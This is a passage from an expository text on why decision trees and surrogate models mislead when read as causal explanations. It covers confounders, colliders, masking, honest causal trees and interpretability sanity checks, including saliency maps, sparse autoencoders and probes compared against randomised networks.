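Now suppose a drug brings the protein down to normal without affecting the illness. Someone who reads the split causally would expect readmissions among the 500 patients with high protein to fall from 330 to 170. But whichever value $x$ the drug gives the protein,

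$$P\big(Y=1\mid do(\text{protein}=x)\big)=0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.3=0.5 .$$

The drug does not change the number of patients who return, which is still 330 of the 500. Because it gives every patient a normal blood test, the test no longer predicts who will return.

The protein is at the root instead of tiredness only because the blood test is more accurate. If the hospital switched to a cheaper kit that was right 70 per cent of the time, the readmission rates on the two sides would be 58 and 42 per cent, and tiredness would move to the root. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) points out that some variables contribute more to prediction merely because researchers measure them with less error.

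A precise proxy can even rank above the cause. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis of the illness, also right 75 per cent of the time, replaces the tiredness question. None of the figures change, so the protein stays at the root, although the illness is the only thing worth treating. Curing it would bring the overall readmission rate down from 50 to 30 per cent.

### Confounders, effects and colliders

The illness in this example is a confounder, a common cause of the attribute and the class. In medical records, the confounder is often the severity of a disease. Marshall redraws a tree for predicting which children with asthma will need hospital treatment. One of its high-risk groups is children with six or more doctors prescribing asthma medicine and nine or more urgent clinic visits. Children with severe asthma probably see more doctors, which could explain the split. But having many prescribers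 could also be a sign of disjointed care that makes the asthma worse. The tree would have the same counts in either case, but giving each child a single doctor would help only if disjointed care were making the asthma worse.

Recording the confounder solves the problem only if the record is accurate. In the hospital example, an analyst who had the doctor's diagnoses could compare high-protein and normal-protein patients with the same diagnosis. The gap in readmission would shrink only from 32 points to 29, because the diagnosis is wrong a quarter of the time. If the diagnosis were always right, the gap would disappear. A tree that splits on the diagnosis first and the protein second makes the same comparison, so a protein split below the diagnosis is poor evidence that the protein itself affects readmission.

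Trees also use effects as predictors. Marshall's example tree predicts which children will develop a lot of new tooth decay. It splits on, among other things, whether a child has more than three fillings in the milk teeth and whether more than five surfaces of those teeth are decayed, missing or filled. Fillings predict new decay because they are a result of old decay, so withholding them would not prevent it. Readers can see this because they know what a filling is, but they could mistake an effect for a cause if the predictor were a laboratory measurement whose place in the disease is unknown.

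Earlier splits can create associations lower in the tree. In the hidden illness example, suppose that a doctor refers a patient to a specialist if the patient is ill or the doctor is unusually cautious. Half of the ill patients and half of the others have a cautious doctor, and neither the caution nor the referral affects readmission. Across all patients, the readmission rate is 50 per cent with either kind of doctor.

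The tree splits first on referral, because 57 per cent of referred patients return to hospital, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Referred patients whose doctor is not cautious must all be ill, and 70 per cent of them return. Those with a cautious doctor include both ill patients and patients who are not ill, and 50 per cent return. The tree therefore splits next on the doctor's caution, which appears to lower the return rate by 20 percentage points. This split would pass a test on held-out data and reappear in new samples, but the association exists only because the tree had already separated out the referred patients.

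A variable with two causes, such as referral here, is called a collider. Del Giudice gives colliders as an example of variables that can improve a predictive model but seriously distort an explanatory one.

The order of the splits also restricts where an attribute can appear. The asthma tree splits first on whether the child has been in hospital during the past six months, and it splits on nine urgent visits only for children who have not. Marshall suspects that having many prescribers and urgent visits may be just as important for children who have been in hospital, though a reader of the tree might conclude otherwise. In the tooth decay tree, being older than 6.7 years goes with higher risk in some branches and lower risk in others. Marshall sees no way to test whether such reversals are real or a by-product of repeatedly dividing the data. An analyst with new cases could at least check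 whether they recur.

### What the tree leaves out

When several variables are highly correlated, a tree may use one and leave out the rest. Loh credits this observation to P. Doyle, who made it about AID trees in 1973. This problem, known as masking, can lead to false conclusions about which variables matter most. Doyle also objected that AID doesn't determine a variable's net effect, which is its effect when the other variables stay the same.

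The hospital tree shows how strong masking can be. Splitting on tiredness gains 0.029 bits at the root, but only about 0.005 bits within each branch after the tree has split on the protein. With 100 patients, each branch holds about 50, and splitting that many on a coin flip gains 0.014 bits on average. Tiredness will therefore seldom stand out, and a reader may conclude that it has nothing to do with readmission. In the version with the doctor's diagnosis, the tree includes the protein, which has no effect on readmission, and leaves out the illness that causes patients to return.

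CART provides a partial check. For each split it looks for surrogate splits, questions about other attributes that divide the cases in nearly the same way, and uses them when a case has a missing value. Tiredness agrees with the blood test for 70 per cent of patients, against 50 per cent for an unrelated question, so it would show up as a surrogate. According to Loh, importance scores based on surrogate splits can help detect masking, although CART tends to favour surrogates with few missing values. The scores indicate that two attributes can stand in for each other, but not which of them, if either, is a cause.

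An attribute may also be missing from a tree because it doesn't vary in the data. If every patient in the records took the same drug, no tree could split on it, even if the drug had prevented half of all readmissions.

### Prediction mistaken for explanation

Del Giudice's prediction-explanation fallacy is to treat a model built for accurate prediction as an explanation, without considering the tradeoffs made for accuracy. "Explanation" here includes careful description as well as causal claims. A model that predicts well may be deliberately biased, because leaving out weak or redundant variables makes it less sensitive to the sample it was fitted to.

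The main examples come from research on brain anatomy. Predictive models can usually tell male from female brains with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but accuracy drops to 60 to 70 per cent when researchers control for total brain volume. Much of what seems to be information about particular regions is therefore information about brain size. In one of the studies that Del Giudice criticises, a model reached 97 per cent accuracy, and the researchers used its weights to conclude that the main differences were in the frontal and limbic lobes. Their method assumed that few features matter, so it was bound to produce a map with few regions.

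The same mistake can lead to a negative conclusion. Another team trained five kinds of classifier on one set of brain measurements. All five were between 86 and 90 per cent accurate, but they relied on different regions, and the team took these differences as evidence against typical male and female brains. Del Giudice replies that when many predictors are correlated, we should expect equally accurate models to use different ones, so these differences don't support the conclusion. The team later acknowledged the problem and revised part of the analysis.

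The same applies to the thousands of near-optimal trees that fit a typical data set. If half of them split on income at the root and half split on age, it would be wrong to infer that neither matters.

### Trees that estimate the effect of a treatment

Trees can support causal conclusions when researchers assign a treatment at random. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, adapt CART to find groups of people for whom a treatment works better or worse. Each person has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. Only one of them ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect on an individual. The target is the average effect among people with attributes $x$,

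$$\tau(x)=E\left[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x\right],$$

and the tree estimates it in each leaf by subtracting the average outcome of the untreated people from that of the treated.

In a randomised trial, this difference estimates a causal effect. Without randomisation, the method needs an assumption called unconfoundedness, which means that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded attributes. If doctors in the hospital example gave a drug mostly to patients who seemed ill to them, and the records didn't capture what the doctors had noticed, the assumption would be false but the tree would look the same.

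Athey and Imbens call their trees "honest" because the program grows and prunes each tree on a random half of the sample and uses only the other half to estimate the effect in each leaf.

While growing the tree, the program looks for splits that increase

$$\frac1N\sum_i\hat\tau(x_i)^2-\frac2N\sum_{\ell}\left(\frac{S_1^2(\ell)}{p}+\frac{S_0^2(\ell)}{1-p}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases in the first half, $\hat\tau(x_i)$ is the estimated effect in the leaf of case $i$, $p$ is the proportion treated, and $S_1^2(\ell)$ and $S_0^2(\ell)$ are the variances of the outcome among treated and untreated cases in leaf $\ell$. The first term rewards splits that separate large effects from small ones, and the second penalises leaves whose estimates will be noisy. A split in a causal tree can therefore score well just by making the outcomes within each leaf more uniform, even if the treatment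 works equally well on both sides.

An honest tree uses one half of the data to choose its splits and the other half to estimate the leaf values, which removes the selection effect from those estimates. The tree will still split on noise, but the resulting leaves will usually differ little in the second half. Ordinary confidence intervals for the leaves are valid however many attributes the program searched, and in Athey and Imbens's simulations they contained the true effect as often as they should.

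The attributes a causal tree splits on are still only markers. Suppose the hospital finds a drug that cures the hidden illness and tests it in a randomised trial. Among patients with high protein, 66 per cent of the untreated and 30 per cent of the treated return to hospital. Among those with normal protein, the figures are 34 and 30 per cent. A causal tree would split on the protein and estimate a benefit of about 36 percentage points for the first group and 4 for the second. Both are real effects of the drug, and a doctor could use them to decide whom to treat. But lowering a patient's protein by other means would not change how much the drug helps, because the protein only marks the illness. The trial randomised the drug and not the protein, so its results don't show what changing the protein would do.

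Honesty also makes the questions less reliable, because the program chooses them using only half of the cases. When a real attribute with a 20-point difference competes with ten coin flips, cutting the sample from 100 cases to 50 lowers the real attribute's chance of reaching the root from just over half to about a third.

*Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compares honest forests, which use separate data to choose splits and to estimate effects, with forests that use all the data for both. The comparison used 7,500 data sets that combined real attributes from an infant health programme with simulated outcomes, so that the true effects were known. In 7,004 of them, at least one kind of forest detected that effects varied. Forests that used all the data for both steps were more accurate in about three quarters of these data sets, and honest forests needed up to 27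 per cent more data to match them. Where the differences in effect were hardest to detect, honest forests were more accurate and needed about 7 per cent less data.

Hou and Fernández-Loría conclude that honesty shouldn't be the default for estimating individual effects, but they still consider it suitable for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. Someone who publishes a tree with an effect in each leaf needs confidence intervals, so this conclusion is a weaker objection to honest trees than to honest forests.

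### Small leaves in honest trees

A more serious objection is that an honest estimate can still come from very few people, because CART can still cut near the edge of a useless attribute's range. Cattaneo and colleagues (2024) proved that honest trees can remain wrong at some points however large the sample, once they are about $\ln\ln n$ levels deep, which is about 3 levels for a billion cases.

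Repeated cuts near the edge can use up a huge sample very quickly. If each cut leaves a group whose size is the square root of the previous group's size, a billion cases become 31,623 after one cut, 178 after two and 13 after three. The proof assumes an outcome that is constant apart from random error, and a version of CART that uses fresh outcomes at every level. It shows only that the probability of a large error somewhere stays above zero, not how large that probability is.

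The tree's average accuracy gives no warning of this. In the same setting, the expected squared error, averaged over the whole population, is at most

$$\frac{2^{K+1}\sigma^2}{n+1}$$

for a tree with $K$ levels, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome. With three levels and 1,000 cases, this is $0.016\,\sigma^2$. In a leaf with four cases the squared error averages $0.25\,\sigma^2$, about sixteen times as much, but so few people belong there that it barely affects the overall figure.

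The 2025 paper by Cattaneo and colleagues extends the argument to causal trees. They assumed a randomised treatment with the same effect on everyone, which should be the easiest case, and studied three ways of scoring splits, each with and without honesty. In all six versions, the largest error anywhere can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. Honesty improves the bound only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln\ln n}$, which is about 1.7 for a billion cases. In simulations with 1,000 people and two attributes, the errors were smallest for people with middling attribute values. They were larger towards the edges and in deeper trees.

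They then used data from a randomised evaluation of job training in the United States. They shuffled the attributes within the treated and untreated groups to remove any real relation between attributes and outcomes, then grew causal trees on the shuffled data. The estimates were again worst where there were few people. Confidence intervals may not help there, because the usual formulas rely on a normal approximation that can fail with so few cases.

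One defence is to require every split to leave at least a fixed share of the cases on each side, as Stefan Wager and Susan Athey's 2018 guarantees for causal forests assume. Cattaneo and colleagues reply that this is a different algorithm from the one most people use, and that it can take several splits to reach a small group that CART would isolate in one. If each side must keep 20 per cent of the cases, for example, isolating 1 per cent of the population takes at least three splits. A minimum leaf size is simpler, but a fixed minimum doesn't grow with the sample, and a large one may combine people who respond differently.

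Averaging many honest trees also helps. The 2024 paper proves that forests of honest one-question trees are nearly as accurate as possible at every point when the outcome is constant. But a forest has no single set of questions to read, so it is little use to someone who wanted a tree for its rules.

### Trees as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers use trees to find ideas worth testing. Murthy (1998), in *Automatic Construction of Decision Trees from Data*, a survey covering several disciplines, lists both description and classification as valuable uses of trees. Marshall thinks clinicians should be sceptical of the groups in a tree, but accepts that most responsible researchers explore their data. Marshall objects to exploring without enough structure, and would have researchers state beforehand whether they expect each attribute to raise or lower the risk. Marshall also questions whether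 an attribute without such an expectation belongs in the analysis.

Athey and Imbens take nearly the opposite view. They want to find subgroups that nobody listed in advance, and they rely on the second half of the sample to catch the false ones. This works well for the effect of a randomised treatment, but it doesn't help with an ordinary tree fitted to hospital records, because confounding is the same in both halves.

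A useful first step is to remove the root attribute and grow the tree again. Without the protein, the hospital tree would have tiredness at the root, which shows that the protein had been masking it. Comparing different kinds of model can also reveal candidates. Del Giudice describes a study of brain structure in which several regions helped a predictive model but showed no significant sex difference in a standard linear model. Del Giudice suggests following up on these regions because the predictive model may have detected interactions that the linear one could not represent.

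The next step depends on the claim. If a trial suggests that a drug works better for patients with high protein, researchers can run another trial with the subgroup and cut-off fixed in advance. To test whether the protein causes readmission, they have to change patients' protein levels. That trial can be small, because the causal reading of the tree predicts a large fall in readmission, from 66 to 34 per cent. With 50 high-protein patients in each group, it would detect a fall of that size 92 per cent of the time.

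When researchers cannot run a trial, they have to list the likely common causes of the attribute and the outcome, measure them accurately and check that the attribute came first. They also need to say which common causes they could not measure, and how strong one would have to be to produce the whole difference.

In the hospital example, a trial of the protein-lowering drug would probably find no benefit. The split would still be worth following up, because something must connect the protein with readmission, and looking for the connection could lead to the illness.

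## Trees fitted to the behaviour of other models

An analyst can test whether an attribute affects a computer model's predictions by changing the attribute and running the model again, which is much easier than running the patient trial needed to find out whether a protein affects readmission. But a neural network or a large forest contains too many numbers for anyone to read, so analysts often fit a decision tree, called a surrogate tree, to the model's behaviour and read that instead.

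Only one step differs from growing an ordinary tree. The analyst collects or invents a set of inputs, runs the model on each, and grows a tree to predict the model's outputs instead of the true classes. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the probability that the tree $T$ and the model $f$ agree on a new input:

$$\text{fidelity}=P\big(T(X)=f(X)\big).$$

Fidelity does not measure whether the model is right. It can also be high for trivial reasons. If a model predicts "no" for 95 per cent of patients, a single-leaf tree that always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 95 per cent.

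### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose a model counts three yes/no symptoms and predicts readmission for anyone with at least two. A tree can reproduce its predictions with 100 per cent fidelity on all eight possible combinations of symptoms by testing the first symptom, then the second, and then the third only if the first two differ. Any of the three symptoms could be at the root, and either of the other two could come next in each branch, so twelve different trees reproduce the model perfectly. In all twelve, it would be a mistake to read the root as the symptom that matters most to the model's predictions, because the model counts all three equally and in no particular order.

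A tree may also use attributes that the model never receives. Suppose a network takes chest scans as input and responds to a shadow on the lung, while the surrogate tree uses only the patients' records. If most patients with the shadow are smokers, a tree that splits on smoking may have high fidelity. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in a patient's record would change the tree's prediction but not the network's.

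### As many labels as the analyst wants

An ordinary tree runs out of cases as it grows, but a surrogate tree need not, because the analyst can generate new inputs and have the model label them. In 2017 Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani published a method that does this at every node. It estimates the distribution of the original inputs, draws new ones that meet every condition on the path to the node, and uses the model's outputs to choose the split. They proved that, with enough samples, the result approaches the tree a greedy learner would grow using the model's output for every input. They also argued that a tree that approximates a model well mirrors its computation, but the symptom-counting model is a counterexample.

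Unlimited labels remove the sampling error in describing the model, but not the error in the model itself. Suppose an analyst trains a forest on the 100 coin-flip cases and then fits a surrogate tree to the forest. There are only 1,024 possible inputs, so the analyst can label them all, and a deep enough tree will match the forest on every one, a fidelity of 100 per cent. Like the forest, the tree will still predict only about half of new cases correctly.

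The usual tests won't reveal the problem. If the forest predicts "yes" for 55 per cent of inputs where the first coin is heads and 45 per cent where it is tails, then 100,000 generated cases will give that split a chi-square value of about 1,000. The split will pass a permutation test and reappear in every new batch of generated cases. It describes the forest accurately, but the forest learned the difference from 100 coin flips, and a forest trained on another 100 would have learned something else.

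### Approximation trees

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) treat these two sources of variation separately. The first is the batch of generated cases. They make new cases by adding small random changes to real ones, label them with a random forest's predicted probabilities, and ask whether another batch of the same size would lead to the same split.

Let $\hat g_1$ be the Gini index after the best split and $\hat g_2$ the index after a rival, where lower is better. With $n$ generated cases, the gap between them is approximately normal with variance $\sigma^2/n$. A second batch would vary just as much as the first, so the two batches' gaps differ with variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The best split should beat this rival again with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if

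$$\hat g_2-\hat g_1> z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The program calculates the probability of losing to each rival and adds these up, which gives an upper limit on the chance of a different split. (It drops hopeless rivals along the way.)

If the total $p$ is above $\alpha$, the program generates more cases. The required number is roughly

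$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2 .$$

If 1,000 cases give a 30 per cent chance of a different split and the target is 10 per cent, the program needs about 6,000 cases. Halving the gap between two splits quadruples the number of cases needed to tell them apart, and no number is enough for an exact tie. The program therefore stops at a set maximum and uses whichever split is ahead at that point.

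In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues fitted trees to the same forest 100 times. The trees all took the same form only when the program could generate up to a million cases per node. Caps of 10,000 and 100,000 each produced several forms. In parallel runs with the same settings, raising the cap hardly changed fidelity, which averaged about 95 per cent. An analyst who checked only fidelity would have seen no reason to generate more than 10,000 cases, and could have reported a tree that differed from the one produced by the next run.

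Getting the same tree each time was harder with real data. From 836 people's answers to an 88-question depression survey, they trained a forest and reduced it to a tree that asks each person at most five questions and agrees with the forest 90 per cent of the time. Even with up to half a million generated cases per split, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 repetitions, probably because many questions in such a survey provide nearly the same information.

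The second source of variation is the original sample. To account for it, Zhou and colleagues use a result specific to random forests. If each tree uses a small random subset of the cases, the forest's predictions are approximately normal, with a variance that can be estimated from the forest itself. At each node, their test picks ten points and checks whether the forest's predictions there differ by more than they would if the true answer were constant and only the sample varied. It repeats this with ten sets of points and averages the p-values. If the average is high, further splits may only describe noise that the forest has fitted.

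To check the test, they generated 500 data sets of 1,000 cases with two attributes. The outcome was −1 when the first attribute was below 0.5 and +1 otherwise, plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. The second attribute had no effect. They trained a forest of 10,000 trees on each data set and fitted an approximation tree to each forest. All 500 approximation trees split first on the true attribute. At the 5 per cent level, that split passed the test in all but three trees, and no further split passed in any of the 500 trees.

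Below the root, these data are pure noise. The forests' predictions still varied there, and a surrogate without a stopping rule could have fitted that variation in detail. Each tree has two nodes below the root, so a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate at each node would have produced a false split in about 10 per cent of the data sets. This test produced none. It is stricter than its nominal level because averaging p-values makes extreme results rarer. It still missed few real splits here because the true difference was twice the standard deviation of the error and there was only one useless attribute. On the depression data, and on criminal records used to predict reoffending, the trees reached their maximum depth before the p-values became large, so the forests contained more structure than about five levels could describe.

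One of the two tests shows that the same forest would lead to the same question again, and the other shows that the node contains some real signal. Zhou and colleagues did not assess whether a forest trained on new patients would lead to the same question. They point out that this gap matters less if the tree replaces the forest in use. The tree then accurately describes how each prediction is made, even if chance helped to choose its questions.

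### Changing the model to test the tree

Besides comparing outputs, researchers can switch parts of a network off or set them to chosen values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small example to show why the choice of intervention matters. A network copies its yes/no input $X$ into two internal units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs "yes" if either unit is on. Switching $B$ off leaves the output correct, which seems to confirm that the network works through $A$. But switching $A$ off confirms equally well that it works through $B$. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help.

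A different intervention shows which explanation is correct. When the input is "no", forcing $A$ on changes the output to "yes", which the explanation based on $B$ alone fails to predict. Likewise, forcing $B$ on rules out the explanation based on $A$ alone. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts every output correctly.

In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024) tested a surrogate tree by intervening on the image classifier VGG16. They fitted the tree to 8,192 internal features of the network, using pictures from 16 classes. Each split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. The tree had 39 nodes, used 17 per cent of the features, and misclassified 7.9 per cent of new pictures, compared with 6.8 per cent for the network.

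When they switched off all the features that the tree didn't use, which were 83 per cent of the total, the network's predictions hardly changed, and they concluded that those features were practically redundant. By the argument about $A$ and $B$, this shows that the tree's features are sufficient for the network to make nearly the same predictions. It doesn't show that the network normally depends on them, because a different 17 per cent might have been sufficient too.

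Their other experiments are more convincing. They used the tree to work out which features to suppress so that every picture would end in the same leaf, then made those changes in the network. The network usually gave the class that the tree predicted, although only about 200 features were critical to each change. Their attempts to stop the network from giving a particular class also mostly worked. A tree with no connection to the network's workings would probably not predict these effects.

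Hada and colleagues' interpretation of the tree's shape has weaker support. In a simpler tree with one leaf per class, they saw a hierarchy based on the backgrounds of the pictures. Container ships and speedboats were near killer whales and coral reefs, which suggests a shared sea background. Another group contained school buses, fire engines, sports cars, airliners and warplanes, which they describe as man-made objects often found on roads, although this description fits warplanes poorly. They suggest that the network might misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road. A set of such pictures would test the idea properly.

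### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A method that produces a convincing explanation of a trained network might produce an equally convincing one for a network with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this problem in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to a classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after.

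Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, changed as they should when the network was randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. In maps from two other methods, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the highlighted values (whether a pixel counted for or against the class) were unrelated to those in the original maps.

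Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which is much like growing a tree on coin flips. The networks learned more than 95 per cent of their training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. An analyst can check a surrogate tree in the same way, by retraining the forest on shuffled classes and fitting a new tree to its predictions. If the new tree matches the original in size and fidelity, neither property is evidence that the original describes anything about the patients.

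A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the test's outcome depends on the pictures used. When a picture contains one object, a map of its outlines looks right whatever the network does. The reply used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed the test it had failed before. Failing a randomisation test on one kind of data is therefore not enough to reject a method in general.

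### Meaningful features in random language models

The same question has come up about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a long list. Another language model reads the passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. The description scores highly if a model can use it to recognise which words activate the latent.

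*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It compared the trained models with versions that had random weights, scoring 100 latents from each autoencoder. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in the smallest.

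Unlike the rules in a coin-flip tree, which fail on new cases because random labels carry no information, these descriptions remain true on new text. A random network still computes a definite function of its input, and its random weights pass on much of the information in the words. If a latent responds to the word "Tuesday", it will also respond to "Tuesday" in new text. The mistake is to attribute this pattern to what the network learned.

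In a control closer to random data, Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so the codes for two occurrences of "Tuesday" were unrelated. The descriptions then scored close to chance. The scores can therefore be used to detect an absence of structure, but not to tell whether structure came from training or from the text.

One simple measurement did separate trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained ones. Earlier studies of chess-playing models and very small language models had found clear differences between trained and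 random networks.

### Measuring what training adds

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper proposes testing explanations of a neural network against many randomised copies of the network, much as a permutation test uses many shuffled data sets.

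Its examples use probes, which are simple models trained to read some property off a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a trained language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than chance, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Probes also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Those using the word codes at the input explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and passing the codes through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added something.

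If we compare the network with guessing, we credit it with information that was already in the words. Comparing it with random copies avoids this, but can lead us to give the trained network too little credit. A trained layer that only preserves useful information will look no better than a random layer that also preserves it, even if only the trained network uses that information.

Some methods pass the control easily, finding few or no concepts in untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in the individual dimensions of a language model's activity. In untrained versions of two models, none of 175 candidates reached the paper's threshold. In an untrained version of a third, 11 did. A separate open-ended search of that untrained model found one feature among 200, which grouped the apparently unrelated words "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and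 "adding".

Another check randomises the tool instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. However, one version allowed each latent's direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning, so the similar scores are weaker evidence against trained autoencoders than they appear.

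Their experiment with artificial data is stronger because the true features were known. They built activity from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Explained variance serves the same purpose here as fidelity does for a surrogate tree, and all four autoencoders scored fairly well on it while missing most of the features.

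Retraining the autoencoder to see whether a latent reappears is a useful further check. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random starting points. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Removing stable latents harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. But the unstable latents as a group occupied much the same region of the model's activity in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each run divided that region differently, just as any of Liu and White's eleven equally informative attributes could end up at the root of the tree.

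Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, combined several of these controls on a network that classifies sprays of particles from simulated collisions. They tested whether removing a latent changed the network's output, whether the latent tracked a known physical quantity, and whether it reappeared in another run. At first they compared removing a latent with removing random directions, and 58 latents passed all three tests. But most directions have little effect on the network's output, so removing a random one usually does nothing, and between 9 and 63 per cent of ordinary latents passed the removal test when only 5 per cent should have.

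With a stricter comparison and a correction for the thousands of latents tested, no latent passed all three tests. As a group, the latents still differed from those of an untrained network: before the correction, 7.5 per cent passed the removal test, compared with 0.27 per cent in the untrained network. Erasing all the known physical quantities from the network's final summary of each spray lowered its accuracy from 74.6 to 41.3 per cent, while erasing equally large random parts lowered it only to 69.9 per cent. This indicates that the network relies on known physics, although Neeraj and Sarkar could not confirm that it does so through any particular latent.
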